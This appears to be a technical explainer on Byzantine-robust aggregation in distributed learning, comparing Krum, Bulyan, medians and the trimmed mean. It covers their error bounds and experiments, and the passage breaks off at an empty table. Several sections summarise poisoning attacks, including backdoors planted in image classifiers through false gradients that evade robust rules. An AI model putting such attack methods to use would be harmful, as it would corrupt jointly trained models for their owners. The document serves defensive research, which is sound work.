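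The match does not extend to the number of parameters, d. The trimmed mean's entire error bound is proportional to d, whereas the lower bound contains only √d, and only in the random error. The median's guarantee applies only if α, plus a term of order √(d log(nm)/m), plus a term for skewness, is less than one half. For a network with a million parameters, this would require millions of machines even if none were corrupt. When this condition fails, the median's breakdown point is still one half, but the theorem does not guarantee accuracy. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that the dependence on d in their results may not be optimal.

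The guarantee is also weaker for neural networks, whose loss functions are not bowl-shaped. Much like Krum's theorem, it shows only that the gradient becomes small at some point during training.

Sending vectors back and forth in every round can be slow, so Yin and colleagues also propose a version with only one exchange. Each machine trains its own model to completion, and the server takes the coordinate-wise median of the finished parameters. They prove that this version has the same error rate as the round-by-round median, but only for quadratic loss functions.

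### Bulyan

Coordinate-wise rules can accumulate small errors across many entries, whereas Krum can miss a huge error in a single entry. *The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium* (2018) identified this weakness in Krum and proposed the rule Bulyan to address it.

Suppose gradients have a million entries, and the errors in an honest worker's entries are independent with a standard deviation of 1. An honest vector is then about 1,000 from the true gradient, and two honest vectors are about 1,414 apart. A corrupt worker who knows the honest vectors sends their average with 500 added to one entry. This vector is about √(1,000,000 + 250,000), or 1,118, from each honest one. It gets a lower score than any honest vector, so Krum selects it.

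Krum's guarantee permits this outcome. The corrupt vector is closer to the true gradient in total distance than a typical honest one. But honest errors spread over all the entries and change direction from round to round, while an attacker can push the same parameter the same way every time. The possible size of this push grows in proportion to √d, so the largest models are the most exposed. A neural network's loss function has many flat regions, and a persistent push can steer training into one that corresponds to a poor model.

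Bulyan adds a coordinate-wise step to Krum. In the version that *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?* (2026) describes, the server applies Krum repeatedly to select n − 2f of the n workers' vectors. For each entry, it then drops the 2f most extreme of the selected values and averages the rest. With 11 workers and f = 2, it selects seven vectors and averages three values per entry. It would drop the added 500. The 2018 paper proves that the attackers' leeway on any one entry then shrinks in proportion to 1/√d instead of growing with √d.

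But Bulyan requires a stricter condition, n ≥ 4f + 3, which ensures that Krum selects at least 2f + 3 vectors. Most of them are then honest, and at least three values remain for each entry after trimming. Bulyan can therefore withstand corruption in fewer than a quarter of the workers. Among 11 workers, it can handle two corrupt ones, compared with four for Krum and five for the coordinate-wise median. The condition on noise also applies to Bulyan, and *Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD* gives it the same factor η as Krum.

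### The first experiments

The early tests used datasets that were small even for the time. According to the reviewers' reports on *Machine Learning with Adversaries* (NIPS 2017), the Krum experiments used 4,601 emails labelled as spam or not spam, and MNIST, which has 60,000 images of handwritten digits. Honest workers computed gradients from batches of only three examples. Krum was much less accurate than simple averaging when no workers were corrupt, but outperformed it when a third were. Larger batches reduced Krum's loss of accuracy, and MultiKrum, with m = n − f, was another attempt to reduce it.

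One reviewer objected that the test of larger batches stopped after 500 rounds, which even with 100 examples per batch would be 50,000 examples by the reviewer's count, less than one pass through MNIST. The same reviewer thought that setting m to the exact number of honest workers assumed knowledge no server would have. Another argued that nobody would accept such a loss of accuracy unless they were certain that a third of their machines would be corrupt.

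The complaint about accuracy was justified, and MultiKrum's later popularity supports it. But the argument about the corrupt share applies to accidental faults rather than attacks. A single malicious worker can completely control an average, so averaging is dangerous even when corruption is rare.

Yin and colleagues also tested their rules on MNIST, with a milder kind of corruption. They divided the images equally among the machines and, on the corrupt machines, replaced each digit's label with 9 minus that digit, so 0 became 9 and 1 became 8. These machines computed their gradients correctly from the false labels, which produced moderate values rather than extreme ones. In the one-exchange version, the corrupt machine used random labels instead. The table gives the share of test images that the trained models classified correctly.

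| Model | Corrupt machines | Mean, no corruption | Mean | Median | Trimmed mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 2 of 40 | 88.0% | 76.8% | 87.2% | 86.9% |
| Convolutional neural network | 1 of 10 | 94.3% | 77.3% | 87.4% | 90.7% |
| Logistic regression, one exchange | 1 of 10 | 91.8% | 83.7% | 89.0% | not tested |

With averaging, mislabelled data on one machine in ten lowered the neural network's accuracy by 17 percentage points. The trimmed mean recovered about 13 of these points and the median about 10. In the simpler model with 40 machines, both rules came within about a point of the accuracy without corruption. These results show protection against bad data, but not against an opponent who designs vectors to defeat the rule. The trimmed mean also had an advantage, since its trim was set to the exact share of corrupt machines.

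*The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium* tests Bulyan on MNIST and CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs. It reports that Bulyan resisted attacks to which earlier rules were vulnerable, but needed larger batches to match a system that used only honest gradients.

### Which rules are in use in 2025 and 2026

The same few rules are still the most common. *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?*, a study of small groups of hospitals that train a model together, compares the coordinate-wise median, the trimmed mean, Krum, MultiKrum, Bulyan and the geometric median. Bareilles and colleagues note that practitioners often prefer MultiKrum to Krum because it performs better in experiments. The number of vectors MultiKrum should average is not settled. The hospital study follows the 2017 experiments and uses n − f, while Gillespie uses n − f − 2 by default. With 11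 workers and f = 2, these settings average nine and seven vectors, respectively. Gillespie also offers Bulyan for cases where attacks on single entries are a concern.

In 2019, *AGGREGATHOR* added MultiKrum and Bulyan to TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning software. Flower, a widely used framework for federated learning, implements Krum as a special case of MultiKrum (*Source code for flwr.serverapp.strategy.krum*).

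Some newer methods give the server information of its own. In FLTrust, the server keeps a small, trusted dataset, computes a reference gradient from it, and gives more weight to workers whose vectors point in a similar direction. Like the trusted reports in the second section, the reference gives the server a basis for choosing between rival groups of workers, so FLTrust's protection depends on how well the trusted data represents the task. *PRoVeFL* (2026), which develops a way to compute robust rules on private data, uses Krum, the trimmed mean and FLTrust as its three representative examples.

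## How do the gradient rules compare on a common measure of error?

The coordinate-wise median, the coordinate-wise trimmed mean, the geometric median and Krum can all withstand the corruption of almost half the workers, so their breakdown points don't show which one a server should use. The theorems in the previous section don't show this either, because Krum's limits the angle between the output and the true gradient, while those for the median and trimmed mean limit the distance from the best parameters. Proofs for different rules also rest on different assumptions about the honest gradients, which makes the rules hard to compare, as Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022) objected in *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy By Resilient Averaging of Momentums*. They proposed measuring every rule by how far its output can be from the average of the honest vectors, relative to the greatest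 distance between any two honest vectors. Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing by Mixing*, replaced the greatest distance with the variance, and their version is now the usual measure.

### The robustness coefficient

Suppose f of n vectors are corrupt, and let x̄ be the average of the n − f honest ones. The robustness coefficient κ (kappa) of an aggregator F is the smallest number for which

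‖F(x₁, …, xₙ) − x̄‖² ≤ κ · (the average of ‖xᵢ − x̄‖² over the honest vectors)

holds for every possible list of vectors and every choice of which n − f are honest. The left side is the squared error of the output. The average on the right is the variance of the honest vectors, so κ is the worst-case squared error as a multiple of that variance. If κ is 0.25, the output is never more than half an honest standard deviation from the honest average.

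In the profit forecast example, three corrupt advisors replaced the lowest three of the 11 forecasts with 1000, and the other eight had an average of 52.5 and a variance of 15.25. The median was 54, so its squared error was 2.25, or 0.15 times the variance. The trimmed mean with k = 3 was 54.8, for a ratio of 0.35. The median did better here, but κ is the largest such ratio over all honest panels and attacks, and in the worst case the trimmed mean does better.

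In training, κ limits how close the model can get to a solution. Allouah and colleagues prove that after many rounds, the squared length of the remaining gradient is at most 4κG², where G² is an upper limit on the variance of the honest gradients. These gradients vary because honest workers hold different data, which is called heterogeneity. A server can therefore reduce the error by choosing a rule with a smaller κ or by making the honest vectors more alike.

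Momentum reduces the differences among honest workers' gradients that come from random batches. Each worker sends a running average of its gradients instead of the latest one. If the past has a weight of 0.9 in this average and the true gradient stays the same, the variance due to random batches falls to about 1/19 of what it was without momentum. Farhadkhani and colleagues prove that momentum combined with a robust rule works for any corrupt minority, without Krum's condition that the gradient be long compared with the noise. In their experiments, either one alone performed poorly against some attacks. Momentum cannot remove heterogeneity, though, because each worker still averages gradients from its own data.

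### The floor that no rule can beat

Suppose eight of ten workers send 0, two send 1, and f = 2. If the eight who sent 0 are the honest ones, their variance is zero, so a rule with a finite κ must return 0. But the honest workers could instead be the two who sent 1 and six of those who sent 0. Their average is 0.25 and their variance is 0.1875. The output of 0 has a squared error of 0.0625, a third of that variance, so no rule can have a κ below 1/3.

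With n workers, f of them corrupt, the same calculation by Allouah and colleagues gives a lower bound of f/(n − 2f). The denominator is again the minimum overlap between two possible honest groups.

| Corrupt share | Lowest possible κ | Corresponding error, in honest standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| 10% | 0.125 | 0.35 |
| 20% | 0.33 | 0.58 |
| 30% | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| 40% | 2 | 1.41 |
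| 45% | 4.5 | 2.12 |
| 49% | 24.5 | 4.95 |

These errors are larger than the median's maximum bias for normally distributed reports, which was 0.14 or 0.25 at 10% corruption, depending on what the attackers could see. The coefficient covers any arrangement of honest vectors, including one where a few honest workers differ sharply from the rest and look exactly like attackers.

### What the published bounds show

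Allouah and colleagues proved upper bounds on κ for four rules. In the table, r stands for the floor, f/(n − 2f).

| Rule | Upper bound on κ | 1% corrupt | 10% | 20% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinate-wise trimmed mean | 6r(1 + r) | 0.06 | 0.84 | 2.7 | 36 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 4(1 + r)² | 4.1 | 5.1 | 7.1 | 36 |
| Geometric median | 4(1 + r)² | 4.1 | 5.1 | 7.1 | 36 |
| Krum | 6(1 + r) | 6.1 | 6.8 | 8 | 18 |

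The bound for Krum applies to a variant that counts one more neighbour in each score than the original. The extra neighbour lets the variant work whenever fewer than half of the workers are corrupt, instead of only when n ≥ 2f + 3.

As corruption becomes rare, only the trimmed mean's bound shrinks to zero. For the other three rules, the actual error also stays substantial. Suppose 500 honest workers send −1, another 500 send 1, and a single corrupt worker also sends 1. The value 1 then has a majority of one, so both medians and Krum return 1. The honest average is 0 and the honest variance is 1, so κ is at least 1 even though only one worker in 1,001 is corrupt. The trimmed mean drops one value from each end and averages the rest, so the corrupt value has little effect and the result is about 0.001.

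### The trimmed mean meets the floor exactly

For the coordinate-wise rules, these upper bounds are much too high, and a short argument gives the exact values. Take single numbers with n = 10 and f = 2. The two corrupt workers raise the trimmed mean most by reporting enormous numbers. The rule then drops those two and the two lowest honest values, and averages the other six. If these six average t above the honest average, the two lowest must average 3t below it. The honest variance is therefore at least

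(6 · t² + 2 · 9t²)/8 = 3t²

so the squared error, t², is at most a third of the variance. That is the floor for this panel. With vectors, squared errors and variances both add up across entries, so the limit stays the same however long the vectors are.

In general, a trimmed mean that drops k values from each end, when f of the n workers are corrupt and f is at most k, has

κ = k/(n − f − k)

When k = f, this value equals the floor. The median is the trimmed mean with the largest possible k. For ten workers that k is 4, so the median's κ is 4/(10 − 2 − 4) = 1. The published upper bounds for this case are 2.7 for the trimmed mean and 7.1 for the median.

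The formula also shows how misjudging f affects κ. Chen, Zhang and Huang (2025) prove in *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning* that a rule built to withstand k corrupt workers has a κ of at least k/(n − f − k) when only f are corrupt. They construct a rule whose κ is at most 84 times this minimum. The trimmed mean's κ equals the minimum. The table shows the trimmed mean's κ for 100 workers, ten of them corrupt.

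| Values dropped from each end | κ | Error, in honest standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | unlimited | unlimited |
| 10 | 0.125 | 0.35 |
| 20 | 0.29 | 0.53 |
| 30 | 0.5 | 0.71 |
| 49 (the median) | 1.2 | 1.09 |

Chen and colleagues therefore recommend never underestimating f and overestimating it as little as possible. In the profit example, trimming more than necessary slightly reduced the error because the honest forecasts were fairly symmetric. The worst case for κ is a lopsided panel, where the extra trimming removes honest values that belong in the average.

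### Krum and MultiKrum

The proof by Bareilles and colleagues that MultiKrum is robust puts limits on its κ and also narrows the range for Krum. Krum's κ is at most

(1 + √2)² · (n − f)/(n − 2f)

which replaces the factor of 6 in the earlier bound with about 5.8. It is at least (n − 2)/(n − 2f + 2) when n is even. For MultiKrum averaging n − f vectors, κ is at most

(n − f)/(n − 2f) · [ √((n − 2f)/(n − f)) + √(2f/(n − f)) + f/(n − f) ]²

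and at least 4f/(n − 2f) if fewer than a third of the workers are corrupt. (Their main theorem prints the inequality for the upper bound the wrong way round, but the proofs leave no doubt about its direction.) With n = 10 and f = 2, the rules compare as follows.

| Rule | κ is at least | κ is at most |
|---|---|---|
| Floor for any rule | 0.33 | – |
| Coordinate-wise trimmed mean | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 1 | 1 |
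| Geometric median | 1 | 7.1 |
| Krum | 1 | 7.8 |
| MultiKrum, averaging eight vectors | 1.33 | 4.4 |

MultiKrum's lower bound comes from an attack in which two honest workers send −1, six send 0, and the two corrupt ones send 0.99. The corrupt vectors are slightly closer to the majority than the honest −1s are, so MultiKrum keeps them and discards the −1s. Its output is about 0.25, while the honest average is −0.25. The trimmed mean drops both pairs and returns 0, so its error is about half of MultiKrum's and its squared error about a quarter.

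The ranges for Krum and MultiKrum overlap, so they do not show which rule is better for this panel. Krum's κ might be 1.5 and MultiKrum's 4, or Krum's might be 7 and MultiKrum's 1.5. MultiKrum has a better guarantee because its upper bound is lower, but that may only mean that its proof is tighter. The table shows that neither rule can have a lower κ than the coordinate-wise median here, and that both have at least three times the κ of the trimmed mean.

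When corruption is rare, MultiKrum is clearly better than Krum. With one corrupt worker in 1,001, the 1,000 vectors that MultiKrum averages include at least 999 of the 1,000 honest ones. The remaining vector may be corrupt, but MultiKrum selects it only if its score is low enough, so it can't be far enough away to move the average much. MultiKrum's error therefore approaches 0 as the corrupt share does, while Krum's κ stays at about 1 or more. The upper bound of Bareilles and colleagues doesn't show this, since it approaches 1 instead of 0. When few workers are corrupt, their bound improves on Krum's only if MultiKrum averages more than about 17% of the vectors.

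### Nearest neighbour mixing

Allouah and colleagues also found a way to fix rules that favour one group of vectors over another. Before applying the rule, the server replaces every vector with the average of its n − f nearest neighbours, including the vector itself. They call this nearest neighbour mixing.

In the example with 500 honest workers at −1, 500 at 1 and one corrupt worker at 1, mixing replaces each vector with the average of its nearest 1,000. A worker at −1 averages all 500 vectors at −1 with 500 of those at 1, which gives 0. A worker at 1 averages all 501 vectors at 1 with 499 of those at −1, which gives 0.002. The median of the mixed vectors is 0.002, compared with 1 before mixing. Mixing also helps when the corrupt value is far from the honest ones. If five workers send 9, 10, 11, 13 and 100, where 100 is corrupt and f = 1, the four honest values all become their average,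 10.75, and any of the rules then returns it.

The proof shows that mixing makes the honest vectors more alike without moving their average far. The variance of the mixed honest vectors, plus the squared shift in their average, is at most 8f/(n − f) times the original variance. A rule with coefficient κ therefore has, after mixing, a coefficient of at most

8f/(n − f) · (κ + 1)

With 1% corruption, mixing lowers Krum's error bound from 6.1 to about 0.57. But it improves the bound only when fewer than about a tenth of the workers are corrupt. At 20% corruption, mixing raises the bound from 8 to 18.

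The experimental results look much better than this bound. Allouah and colleagues trained a neural network on the MNIST digits with 17 workers, four of them corrupt. The honest workers held very different mixes of digits. The table shows the accuracy of each rule under the most damaging of five attacks. Without corruption, accuracy was 98%, and guessing would give about 10%.

| Rule | Alone | With bucketing | With nearest neighbour mixing |
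|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 10% | 36% | 70% |
| Geometric median | 58% | 40% | 75% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 19% | 43% | 75% |
| Coordinate-wise trimmed mean | 27% | 43% | 79% |

Bucketing is an earlier method that divides the vectors into random groups and averages each group before applying the rule. It reduces the variance among honest vectors on average but not in every round, and one corrupt vector corrupts its group's average. With 17 workers in groups of about two, four corrupt workers can corrupt four of the nine averages.

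Mixing improved every rule's worst result but didn't help against every attack. Under an attack that hides false vectors within the spread of the honest ones, the geometric median reached 92% accuracy alone and 81% with mixing. All these figures are the highest accuracy reached during training, so the final models may have been less accurate.

The results also show that κ is a poor predictor of performance in practice. The trimmed mean has the lowest possible κ, so mixing cannot improve it by that measure, yet mixing raised its worst accuracy from 27% to 79%. Without mixing, the geometric median did twice as well as the trimmed mean despite having a higher κ. κ describes the worst single round for the worst set of honest vectors, whereas a trained model's accuracy depends on hundreds of more ordinary rounds. Allouah and colleagues suggest that an average-case analysis could explain why mixing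 helps the trimmed mean.

Better forms of mixing may exist. *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness* (2026) shows that the server in effect simulates one round of the kind of exchange that Gaucher and colleagues studied for networks without a central server. Other versions of that exchange lead to other mixing methods, some with tighter guarantees.

### Why some papers find a factor of √d

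In these formulas, κ does not depend on d, the number of entries in each vector. Yet an earlier section explained that the errors of the coordinate-wise and geometric medians can grow with √d. Both results are correct because κ, unlike the earlier result, measures error relative to the total variance over all entries, which also grows with d.

In the earlier example, honest reports had 10,000 entries with a standard deviation of 1 each, and a corrupt tenth of the panel shifted the coordinate-wise median by 14, which is 14 times the standard deviation in any one direction. The squared error of 196 is only about 0.02 times the total variance of 10,000, far below the median's worst case of 1.25 at this level of corruption. Filtering methods would make the error in this example many times smaller, but that advantage doesn't show up in κ, because κ measures a rule's worst case and the lower bound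 of f/(n − 2f) already applies to vectors that differ in just one entry.

In other papers, the dependence on the dimension d comes from the proof. Farhadkhani and colleagues measured error relative to the greatest distance between honest vectors, and their coefficient for the coordinate-wise median could grow with √d. Allouah and colleagues later showed that even under that definition, the coefficient is at most √(κ/2), which does not depend on d.

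Bolatov, Horváth and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust Optimization under (L_0, L_1)-Smoothness*, use a version of κ without the squares, which compares the error with the average distance of honest vectors from their mean. Their coefficient for the coordinate-wise median is

2√d · (1 + f/(n − 2f))

For a model with a million parameters, the factor √d makes this guarantee 1,000 times weaker. The factor is avoidable, although Bolatov and colleagues call it a known limitation of coordinate-wise rules under such definitions. It arises because they add up the errors in all the entries and then convert the sum into an ordinary distance. The error in each entry is at most a constant times the average honest deviation in that entry. If we instead collect these deviations into one vector per worker and apply the triangle inequality, the error of the whole vector is at most the same constant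 times the average length of those vectors, with no factor of √d.

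## Why does robust training fail before half of the workers are corrupt?

The robustness coefficient κ limits a rule's error in a single round. Training repeats that round hundreds or thousands of times, and each output changes the model for which the workers compute their next gradients. A rule that withstands the corruption of nearly half the workers in one round may therefore fail to protect the finished model from a smaller corrupt group. One reason is that honest workers with different data may disagree so much that an unusual honest worker looks like a corrupt one. Another is that corrupt workers can send ordinary-looking vectors that always err in the same direction, and these small errors add up over many rounds.

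### Two measures of honest disagreement

Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, describe heterogeneity with two constants, G and B. For every setting of the model's parameters, the honest gradients must satisfy

variance of the honest gradients ≤ G² + B² · ‖g‖²

where g is the average honest gradient. Each worker uses all of its data in every round, so random batches play no part. G covers the disagreement that remains at the best model, where g is zero. B covers disagreement that grows as the model gets worse and g gets longer.

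Earlier theory mostly used G alone, which sets a fixed limit on disagreement. That limit does not hold even for least-squares regression, the standard way of fitting a line to data. In an example from the paper, a model has one parameter, θ. One worker's gradient is θ, and the other's is 0 because θ does not affect how well the model fits that worker's data. The average gradient is θ/2 and the variance is θ²/4, which exceeds any fixed limit once θ is large enough. But the variance always equals the square of the average gradient, so G = 0 and B² = 1 describe this pair exactly.

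Allouah and colleagues prove that no training method can guarantee a finite error unless

f/n < 1/(2 + B²)

The breakdown point of training is therefore one half only when B is zero.

| B² | Breakdown point | Corrupt workers tolerated among 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 49 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 33 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 24 |
| 8 | 1/10 | 9 |

The formula follows from the robustness coefficient. The squared error of the server's output is at most κ times the honest variance, so it can reach κ(G² + B²‖g‖²). When the model is bad, g is long and the second term dominates. If κB² is 1 or more, the error can be as long as the gradient and cancel it, so the model may never improve, however bad it is. The lowest possible κ is f/(n − 2f), for which the condition κB² < 1 becomes f/n < 1/(2 + B²). Allouah and colleagues knew of no rule with exactly this κ, but the coordinate-wise trimmed mean has it, as the previous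 section showed. Training with a trimmed mean therefore has a guarantee for any corrupt fraction below this limit.

### Two cases that the server cannot tell apart

An example with four workers, one of them corrupt, shows why no method can do better when B² = 2. The model again has one parameter. The value 0 fits worker A's data best, and 1000 fits worker D's data best. Any value fits the data of B and C equally well, so their gradients are always zero.

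If D is corrupt, the honest workers are A, B and C, and the best value is 0. If A is corrupt, the honest workers are B, C and D, and the best value is 1000. The server receives the same reports in both cases, so its answer is off by at least 500 in one of them. D could have favoured a million or any larger number instead, so the error has no limit.

In both cases, the three honest gradients are some number x and two zeros. Their average is x/3 and their variance is 2x²/9, twice the square of the average, so B² is 2. The table gives a breakdown point of one quarter for this value, which is also the fraction of workers that are corrupt.

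The deadlock resembles the one in the second section, where five advisors report 0 and five report 100. But to cause this one, the corrupt workers only have to be half of the workers whose data is relevant to the question, not half of all workers.

The published proof has the same structure but gives the middle group a slight preference for 0. B then limits how much weaker that preference can be than the others', and G limits how far apart the two rival answers can be. At or above the breakdown point, the middle group's preference can be as weak as we like, and the rivals can then be as far apart as we like. Below it, the proof gives a minimum error instead. For general loss functions, the squared length of the gradient that remains after training can be at least

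¼ · f/(n − (2 + B²)f) · G²

and an ideal aggregator brings it down to four times this value. The fraction grows quickly near the breakdown point. With B² = 2, it is 1 when 20% of the workers are corrupt and 6 when 24% are. With B = 0, it would be 0.33 and 0.46. Training may also slow down, because the guaranteed progress per round shrinks by the factor 1 − κB². With 20% corrupt and B² = 2, the guarantee requires about three times as many rounds. Allouah and colleagues observed slower training in an experiment, but they do not know whether every method must suffer from it.

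B can be large in ordinary problems. If every worker's loss function is convex, B² is at most 2L/μ − 1, where L is the greatest curvature of any honest worker's loss and μ is the smallest curvature of their average. If L/μ is 10, this bound is 19, which guarantees success only when fewer than 1 in 21 workers are corrupt, though the true B may be much smaller.

The formula also describes the hardest problem with a given B, and other problems can be easier. *On the Gradient Heterogeneity Dynamics of Adversarially Robust Federated Regression* (2026) tracks how disagreement among honest workers changes during training, instead of assuming a single worst-case value. For regression, it gives an error bound that holds whenever fewer than half of the workers are corrupt.

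### A test with one digit per worker

Allouah and colleagues tested the early breakdown on the MNIST digits. They made the data as uneven as possible by giving each of ten honest workers images of a different digit. They then added between one and nine corrupt workers, which reversed their gradients, and trained a logistic regression model for 500 rounds. The server applied nearest neighbour mixing and then the trimmed mean, the median, the geometric median or Krum.

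All four combinations failed once more than a quarter of the workers were corrupt. With ten honest workers, three corrupt ones make up 23% of the total and four make up 29%, so the test cannot show where between those two percentages failure begins.

Training can therefore fail when well under half of the workers are corrupt, and switching between these four rules does not prevent it. The experiment does not confirm the formula, because it did not measure B independently. The mixing step may also be partly responsible for the failure. Its proven κ is above the minimum, and *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data* (2026) notes that steps such as mixing and bucketing can reduce a rule's breakdown point.

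The corrupt workers used only one kind of attack. One successful attack is enough to show that a rule fails when more than a quarter of the workers are corrupt, but a different attack might succeed with fewer.

Uneven data does not always cause failure when a quarter of the workers are corrupt. In another of the paper's experiments, seven honest workers each held a single data point for a regression task, and three more workers, 30% of the total, were corrupt. The trimmed mean with mixing still trained a good model under four kinds of attack.

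### Small errors that add up

The second cause is random variation among honest gradients, which occurs even when all honest workers draw their data from the same source, because each uses a different random batch. If a false vector is no further from the average than honest vectors usually are, a rule that uses only one round's gradients has no basis for rejecting it. The harm in that round is small, like the maximum bias of the median when few advisors are corrupt.

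Honest workers' errors change direction from round to round and mostly cancel, but a consistent bias accumulates. Suppose every round adds a random error of typical size 0.2 and a constant bias of 0.1. After 400 rounds, the random errors typically add up to 0.2 × √400 = 4, and the bias adds up to 40. In real training, the gradient pushes back against the bias, so the model settles where the two balance. Because the gradient is weak near the best model, even a small bias can keep training from reaching the best model.

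A small error can also reverse the direction of a step. If three honest gradients are −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, their average is 0.1. Two corrupt workers can move the median to −0.1, which is an honest value but has the wrong sign. Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2019) argue in *Fall of Empires* that limiting the distance between the output and the true gradient is therefore not enough.

*Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) proves that this weakness affects every rule that ignores which worker sent which vector. Suppose first that every worker is honest and has a one in ten chance of drawing an unusual batch with a gradient of 10. All other gradients are 0, so the true gradient is 1. Now suppose instead that honest gradients are always 0, and the same corrupt tenth of the workers send 10 in every round. In both cases, about a tenth of the reports the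 server receives are 10, so a server that does not track the senders cannot determine whether the right answer is 1 or 0.

By their theorem, an error in the loss of at least order δσ²/μ remains no matter how many rounds are run, where δ is the corrupt share, σ² is the variance due to random batches and μ is again the smallest curvature. The theorem covers Krum, Bulyan, the trimmed mean and both medians.

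### The damage measured in 2019

Two papers from 2019 showed that the problem was serious in practice. In *A Little Is Enough*, Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg (2019) trained image classifiers with 51 workers. Without corruption, their network reached 59.6% accuracy on the CIFAR-10 photographs. The table shows how much accuracy it lost when a fifth of the workers sent false values within the spread of the honest values. The losses are percentages of 59.6%, not percentage points, since the network could not lose 66 points.

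| Rule | Accuracy lost | Approximate accuracy left |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging | 28% | 43% |
| Trimmed mean (a variant) | 45% | 33% |
| Bulyan | 52% | 29% |
| Krum | 66% | 20% |

Plain averaging did best because it dilutes moderate false values with all the honest ones, while Krum can output a corrupt vector unchanged. Krum lost a third of its accuracy even when only 5% of the workers were corrupt. Averaging is still not robust, because a single worker can control the result completely by sending a more extreme vector.

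Baruch and colleagues also tested backdoors, which make a model give a chosen wrong answer whenever its input contains a certain pattern. On MNIST with 24% of the workers corrupt, the backdoor worked on almost every image with the pattern under all three robust rules. Accuracy on ordinary images fell by less than one percentage point, so accuracy checks alone would have shown little sign of the backdoor.

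Xie and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 with 25 workers and corrupted as many as each rule formally allows, 12 for the median and 11 for Krum. Training failed under both rules. They suggested that the median had done so well in the experiments of Yin and colleagues because the corrupt machines there used swapped labels, which probably produce errors on both sides of the honest values. Such errors partly cancel.

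The test by Xie and colleagues shows that the formal limits are too generous, but few systems would face as many corrupt workers as it used. Baruch and colleagues found heavy damage when 20% of workers were corrupt, well within the limits of every rule they tested, though their network was small and not very accurate to begin with.

### What a memory of past rounds restores

The server can respond to an attack spread over many rounds by combining each worker's reports across rounds, most commonly with momentum. As the previous section explained, momentum reduces the random variation in honest reports, but a constant bias stays the same size. False values that were inside the honest spread then fall far outside it, unless the attackers make the bias much smaller.

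Karimireddy and colleagues prove that momentum removes the lasting error when all honest workers draw from the same data. The aggregator must have a squared error of at most a constant times the corrupt share times the honest variance. The trimmed mean meets this condition for corrupt shares comfortably below one half, but the median does not, because its error can stay large when corruption is rare. After T rounds, the average squared length of the gradient is then of order

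√( σ²/T · (1/n + δ) )

which shrinks to zero as training continues. With 25 workers, 1/n is 0.04. If five of them are corrupt, the sum in brackets is 0.24, so the server needs about six times as many rounds for the same accuracy. Adding workers does not remove the term δ.

The same paper introduces a rule called centered clipping, which uses the server's previous output as a reference point. The server subtracts that point from each new vector, shortens any difference longer than a fixed radius, and adds the average of the differences to the reference point. Suppose the last output was 10, the radius is 3, and five workers report 9, 10, 11, 13 and 100. The differences are −1, 0, 1, 3 and 90. The server shortens the last one to 3, as it would if the fifth worker had reported a million. The average difference is then 1.2, so the output is 11.2, close to the honest workers' average of 10.75.

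The proven guarantee for centered clipping is weak, because it covers only corrupt shares of up to 10% and contains a factor of 4,000, which the researchers did not try to reduce. The experiments were more encouraging. They used 25 workers, five of them corrupt in most tests, to train a 20-layer network on CIFAR-10. Momentum generally improved every rule. Centered clipping did best in almost all the tests, and against the two attacks from 2019 it performed nearly as well as training without corruption.

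Clipping also preserved rare data that other rules discarded. In a test without corrupt workers, each digit in the MNIST data was half as common as the one before, so the two most common digits made up 75% of the images. Each of 16 workers computed its gradient from one image at a time. Models trained with the median, the geometric median or Krum reached only about 75% accuracy because they learned just those two digits. Models trained with the trimmed mean or centered clipping were not limited to 75%.

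Memory does not solve the problem of honest disagreement. In the example with workers A to D, the server could keep records for a thousand rounds and still not know whether A or D was corrupt. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD* (2026) proves a lower bound on the error from heterogeneity that also holds for robust training with momentum.

Memory also helps only if the same workers stay corrupt. Karimireddy and colleagues point out that if the corrupt group can change in every round, their lower bound applies to all methods, including those with memory. Xie and colleagues had chosen a new random group of corrupt workers in each round. *Dynamic Byzantine-Robust Learning* (2024) adds that a worker that becomes honest again may keep doing harm for a while, because its running average still contains the earlier false values.

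### Recent tests with uneven data

In *SpectralKrum*, Tripathi, Sharma and colleagues (2025) compared a new defence with eight existing ones under seven kinds of attack. They divided the CIFAR-10 images so unevenly that some participants might get only a few of the ten classes, and ran more than 56,000 rounds in total. Krum's mean accuracy across the attacks was only 26–28%, compared with 10% for guessing, and the coordinate-wise median did better.

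The new rule finds the few directions in which the server's past outputs varied most, applies Krum to the new vectors along those directions only, and rejects vectors with an unusually large component outside them. This helped against some attacks that steer the model in a particular direction. It gave no consistent advantage against swapped labels or false vectors that lie within the spread of the honest ones, and Tripathi and colleagues do not claim that it is better overall.

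### Pools of four to six participants

Often only three to six hospitals train a model together. *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?* tested the common rules on three real medical collaborations, using 54,214 training runs. Four hospitals predicted heart disease, six regions predicted breast cancer survival, and six centres classified images of skin lesions. The table shows which rules meet their own conditions in groups of this size. Its last row applies the formula 1/(2 + B²).

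| | 4 participants, 1 corrupt | 6 participants, 1 corrupt | 6 participants, 2 corrupt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median, geometric median | yes | yes | yes |
| Trimmed mean | same as median | yes | same as median |
| Krum, MultiKrum | no | yes | no |
| Bulyan | no | no | no |
| Disagreement that any method can withstand | B² below 2 | B² below 4 | B² below 1 |

When two of four participants are corrupt, no aggregation rule is valid. Bucketing cannot help a pool of four even if only one participant is corrupt, because it needs at least three groups of two or more members.

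The next table shows the results when every participant was honest but the server was configured to tolerate one corrupt participant. The heart disease figures are accuracy, the breast cancer figures are the percentage of patient pairs that the model ranked correctly by survival, and the skin image figures are accuracy averaged over lesion types. All participants had equal weight.

| Rule | Heart disease | Breast cancer | Skin lesions |
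|---|---|---|---|
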